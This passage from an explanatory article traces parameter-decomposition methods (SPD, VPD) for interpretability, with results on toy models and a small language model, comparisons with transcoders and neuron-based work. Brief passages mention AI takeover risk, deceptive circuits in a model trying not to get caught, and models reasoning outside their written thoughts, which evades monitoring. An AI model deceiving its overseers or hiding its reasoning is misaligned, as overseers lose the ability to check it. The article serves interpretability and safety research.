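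Suppose that on some input, component A adds 3 to an output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the test would allow both to count as unneeded, even though the network is using them. With random masks, SPD might keep 20% of A and 90% of B. Their total effect is then 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1 instead of 0, so training raises the importance of both. Random masks test many points across a region of parameter space, rather than the single point reached by removing everything together.

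Random masks still can't cover every combination, and SPD could miss one that is rare but harmful. The team found that one random draw per training step was enough for the toy models. Their next method also searches for the most damaging masks.

### What SPD found

On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the true columns almost exactly, with very little shrinkage. The team then added a step in the middle of the model that multiplies the two-dimensional activations by the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. APD failed on this version. The figures below compare the learned columns with the true ones in similarity and length, where 1 is a perfect score for both.

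| Toy model | APD similarity | APD length | SPD similarity | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The identity matrix was a test for feature splitting, because a method that describes activations could always divide this step among more features. The faithfulness requirement prevents this. If five subcomponents each passed one of the pentagon's directions through at full strength, they would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Scaling each down to 0.4 would correct the sum, but a single subcomponent would then pass on only 40% of its feature, so the network would still need the others. SPD had 20 subcomponents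 available and used two for the identity matrix, both of which were needed on almost every input.

In the network with 50 neurons, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. In the matrix leading out of them, APD had found about 100 components, one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together and so formed one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that a badly chosen k had led APD to the wrong answer. They had good reasons, since SPD's version matched the original network more closely and fitted their theory better. But they admitted that they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right, so the toy model had no known solution for this matrix to check against.

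SPD also decomposed a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, which APD had struggled with. Each function's component spanned all three layers. But the results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed.

One result did look like feature splitting. When the team set the importance penalty too high, the matrix leading out of the neurons split into roughly one subcomponent per function. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this to a mistake in the method. To keep training from getting stuck, SPD had let g fall slightly below zero, so a mask could be negative and subtract a subcomponent instead of removing it. Negative masks made training unstable, and when Bushnaq and colleagues kept the masks at zero or above, the splitting largely disappeared.

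### Can circuits in superposition add up to the weights?

A reader of the LessWrong post on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* doubted that the method could do anything useful with superposition. The reader argued that if a network uses the same weights for several computations at once, the parts should add up to more than the weights, which the faithfulness loss doesn't allow. SPD would then find either a set of independent directions or one large linear map. The 50-neuron network seemed to be an example. Its 100 inputs lie in a 1,000-dimensional space, where they are easy to read separately, and SPD gave no insight into the more interesting matrix leading out of the neurons.

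One of the paper's authors disagreed. In the team's theory of circuits in superposition, the circuits interfere with one another, but their weights add up to those of the network, and there can't be more circuits than weights. The author also thought a single large map was the right answer for the second matrix, because giving each circuit its own output would add a lot of noise, so a network would be unlikely to do it. The author had made the same mistake as the reader until a colleague, Linda Linsefors, pointed it out.

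This is a reasonable answer, but it rests on theory. The author agreed that the 50-neuron network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". The reader also doubted that SPD could find more subcomponents than a matrix's larger dimension. The author was fairly confident that it could, but conceded that no toy model in the paper showed this directly. The toy results therefore support SPD well where the parts are simple and known, but provide much less evidence about networks that actually compute in superposition.

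Moving to language models also required an automatic way to group subcomponents. The team had grouped them by eye in the toy models, where the groups were obvious. Goodfire added that SPD was still noticeably sensitive to its settings and had been tried only on models where the team knew what to look for.

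## Mid-2025 to 2026: A small language model, and what Braun expects of such research

In June 2025, the month the SPD paper came out, Braun also posted *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an estimate of how much AI could speed up this kind of research. His team's usual routine was to run a version of the method on toy models with many different settings, study the metrics and plots to find what was going wrong, and then try more settings or change the training loss. Braun thought AI agents could do much of this, leaving people to review the results and choose what to try next. He thought that with 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools but not to models, his research might go three to five times as fast as it had a year earlier. Slightly more capable models might make it ten times as fast. He had previously believed that a tenfold speedup would require AI so capable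 that the risk of a takeover would be very high.

Two months later he added an update saying he had generalised too far from his recent work. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the metrics were less clear, and the team spent more of its time thinking about which variants made sense. He now expected better tools to give a speedup of only 1.5 to 2 times, though he stood by the higher figure for the toy-model work.

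### What VPD adds to SPD

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a decomposition of a small but complete language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its causal importances, which limit how much of each subcomponent a mask may remove. Braun trained the language model and managed the code jointly with Oliver Clive-Griffin. Bushnaq devised the adversarial loss, and Braun contributed part of the procedure for training with it.

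SPD's random masks can miss a harmful combination of subcomponents. Suppose 100 subcomponents are supposedly unneeded on some input. Half add 0.1 to an output and half subtract 0.1, so they cancel out. Random masks would usually leave a total within about 0.6 of zero. But a mask that keeps the 50 positive subcomponents and removes the 50 negative ones gives a total of 5, and random sampling would almost never produce that mask.

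VPD searches for such masks by gradient ascent. It computes how the damage to the output would change with each mask value, shifts all the values in the direction that increases the damage, and repeats. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage. To save computing time, VPD takes only three of these steps per batch and starts each batch from the previous batch's result. It still uses random masks as well, partly so that training doesn't improve the worst case at the expense of the average one.

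VPD's other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that are often important. Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each at 50 different positions in a batch of text. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce SPD's penalty, because the importances add up to 100 either way. VPD's penalty grows roughly as n·log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of positions at which a subcomponent is important. The penalty would be about 666 for the single subcomponent and about 567 in total for two separate ones, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues weren't confident that this was the best way to make subcomponents simple, but it worked well enough in practice.

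### Results on the language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, VPD used 9,972, with an average of 205 active at each position.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of total training compute the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

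| Version of the model | CE loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, nothing masked | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the subcomponents add up to almost the original weights. The loss of 2.94 is more informative because it comes from running only the subcomponents to which VPD assigns any importance. With only these running, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. So the active subcomponents explain much of what the model does, but running them alone loses most of what the model learned in the later part of its training.

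Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore ruin the output.

### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Their example is a fake decomposition with a separate component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. The decomposition would look perfect if researchers always removed all the other components together, but it would only be a lookup table. The robustness requirement rules it out because the output must stay the same when any combination of the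 other components is present, and those components would interfere.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. In theories of superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. Even if the decomposition were correct, an adversary free to choose any mask could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative noise, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. In evaluation, the team therefore made the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, so that it had to find faults that recur across texts.

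The team didn't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggested requiring the decomposition to withstand the ablations a researcher might realistically make, for example to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology. This is sensible for someone planning a particular edit, but less helpful for explaining the whole model. The team said it was unclear whether their decomposition was robust enough for that, though they suspected that future versions could be much more robust.

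A test on the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how a search without an adversary can go wrong. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without adversarial masks, the team found only six subcomponents needed for this prediction. They formed two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb and promoting pronouns. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to add back, the probability fell below 0.0005.

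With adversarial masks, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the small graph left out most of the relevant computation, such as whatever suppresses other predictions, and that much of the earlier research on subnetworks probably has the same problem. The six subcomponents show that a small circuit can reproduce a model's output yet poorly explain how the model produces it. But since the search covered a single sentence, some of the 150 may matter only because the adversary could exploit noise on that sentence.

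### Comparison with transcoders

The team compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a whole MLP layer using a few active features at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Transcoders trained the standard way, by comparing activations layer by layer, increased the CE loss more than VPD did at the same sparsity, on all three measures of sparsity the team tried.

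But VPD trains on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in this test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on the output too. When transcoders replace all four MLP layers, the later ones can read either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from the earlier replacements. The team tried both kinds of input in training and in testing, with these increases in CE loss:

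| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappeared when the training objectives matched, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for. Under other conditions they did far worse, probably because they had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors instead of imitating each layer. VPD's performance was stable, perhaps partly because its varied masks expose it to many kinds of partial replacement during training. The comparison doesn't show how transcoders would perform if trained on a similar mixture.

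The team also asked a language model to spot the odd one out among texts that activated the same subcomponent or feature. Once the team ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders with standard training and better than those trained on the output.

VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual amount, VPD used about the same number, while larger transcoders used more features. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for features in small and large per-layer transcoders. This second result is harder to interpret because VPD's subcomponents generally had low similarity across these runs, so there were few matches of any kind.

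Different random seeds also gave quite different subcomponents, a problem that end-to-end SAEs had in 2024. The directions that subcomponents read from and write to had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between seeds. Transcoders trained on the output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those with standard training scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions rather than a unique one.

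### An attention behaviour and an edit

Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match well. In layer 1 of the model (counting from zero), one of the six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would usually call it the previous-token head and study it separately, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

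VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together produce much of this behaviour in several heads. Their interaction is strongest at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. This is good causal evidence that the computation is distributed across heads, which would be hard to see by studying one head at a time.

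The team also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all on the same characters elsewhere. Because it has rank one, it reads from one direction and writes to another. They replaced the direction it writes to with the one for the token "o", which made the model predict surprised faces.

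The edit worked, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small adjustment to the weights, had fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text when given 947 examples. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but not in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues admitted that they had cherry-picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The experiment shows that a subcomponent can have a specific, controllable role, but it does not yet show that VPD is a better way to edit models.

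### Is the method ready for larger models?

When the team announced VPD, they wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Goodfire's *Paper Summary* said more cautiously that reaching larger models would probably require further changes to the technique. The results better support the second statement, because the largest model in the paper is tiny by current standards and decomposing it loses a noticeable part of the model's performance.

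Compute is another concern. Based on the paper's settings, the team trained the model on about 52 billion tokens and the decomposition on about 13 billion, with several passes through the model at each step. Bushnaq and colleagues also reported that a new model usually needs extensive tuning of the learning rates and the importance penalty, and that deeper models may need more adversarial steps. The method could still work on larger models, but these results don't show that it is ready for them.

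A reader of the announcement raised a more basic objection, that VPD seems to rely on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. For example, circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might rarely be active on pretraining text but be active much more often in a model that later training had made deceptive.

The attention result partly answers this. The query subcomponent is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and VPD still isolated them. But the objection still applies when one matrix contains several mechanisms that are always active. If two subcomponents are both needed at every position, the training loss depends only on their sum, and many other pairs have the same sum. The loss would then not favor the pair that matches the model's real mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues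 assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input, so how well VPD scales depends partly on how true this is of larger models.

### The case for neurons

Other researchers have questioned whether MLP layers need a learned decomposition. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Some of the strongest later arguments came from Goodfire, where Braun works.

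In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Braun and his coauthors had found a neuron for dog noses and metal poles. Cammarata blamed flaws in its architecture for the confusing neurons in its later layers. With improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, without a larger model or more data. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons' positive or negative sides in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on which weak activations count and what qualifies as one job.

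Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model about 500 times the size of the one VPD decomposed, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

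Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions the same month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. In *Part 2*, they found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

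This work weakens one of the original reasons for parameter decomposition, that neurons make poor units. Neurons also have practical advantages, since they need no training and researchers have already studied them in much larger models. But the work covers only MLP layers, while VPD's most distinctive result is in attention. VPD also doesn't replace the network with a different kind of model, so the usual complaint about SAEs, that researchers end up studying a substitute, applies less to VPD. A direct comparison of neurons and subcomponents in the same model would be more informative, but the VPD paper concentrated on comparisons with transcoders.

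### Braun on security and the direction of the field

Braun explained in an undated LessWrong comment why he works on interpretability and not on model security, which includes protecting a model's weights from theft. He said he was excited about an interpretability project his team had just started and hoped he had a positive influence on it, and that he hadn't worked out what would help most with security. His ideas for security work included forecasting which models adversaries would try to steal and how likely they were to succeed, and building demonstrations to convince national security officials that AI would become a top target. He planned to spend more time on the subject.

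In another undated comment, Braun worried that interpretability researchers were trying to "cash in" too early on methods with known flaws. He was glad that many of them were testing the best current methods, but thought too few were looking for new theories of how networks work. He didn't think the problem was as hard as those in physics or mathematics. He wanted large AI companies to start more varied teams, and funders to support less popular approaches.

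Two of the largest AI companies have since put less emphasis on complete explanations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could address more directly. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models were doing more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, which makes monitoring their internal activity more urgent. VPD is still far from explaining a network's mechanisms fully, since its graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another but not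 the functions that connect them.
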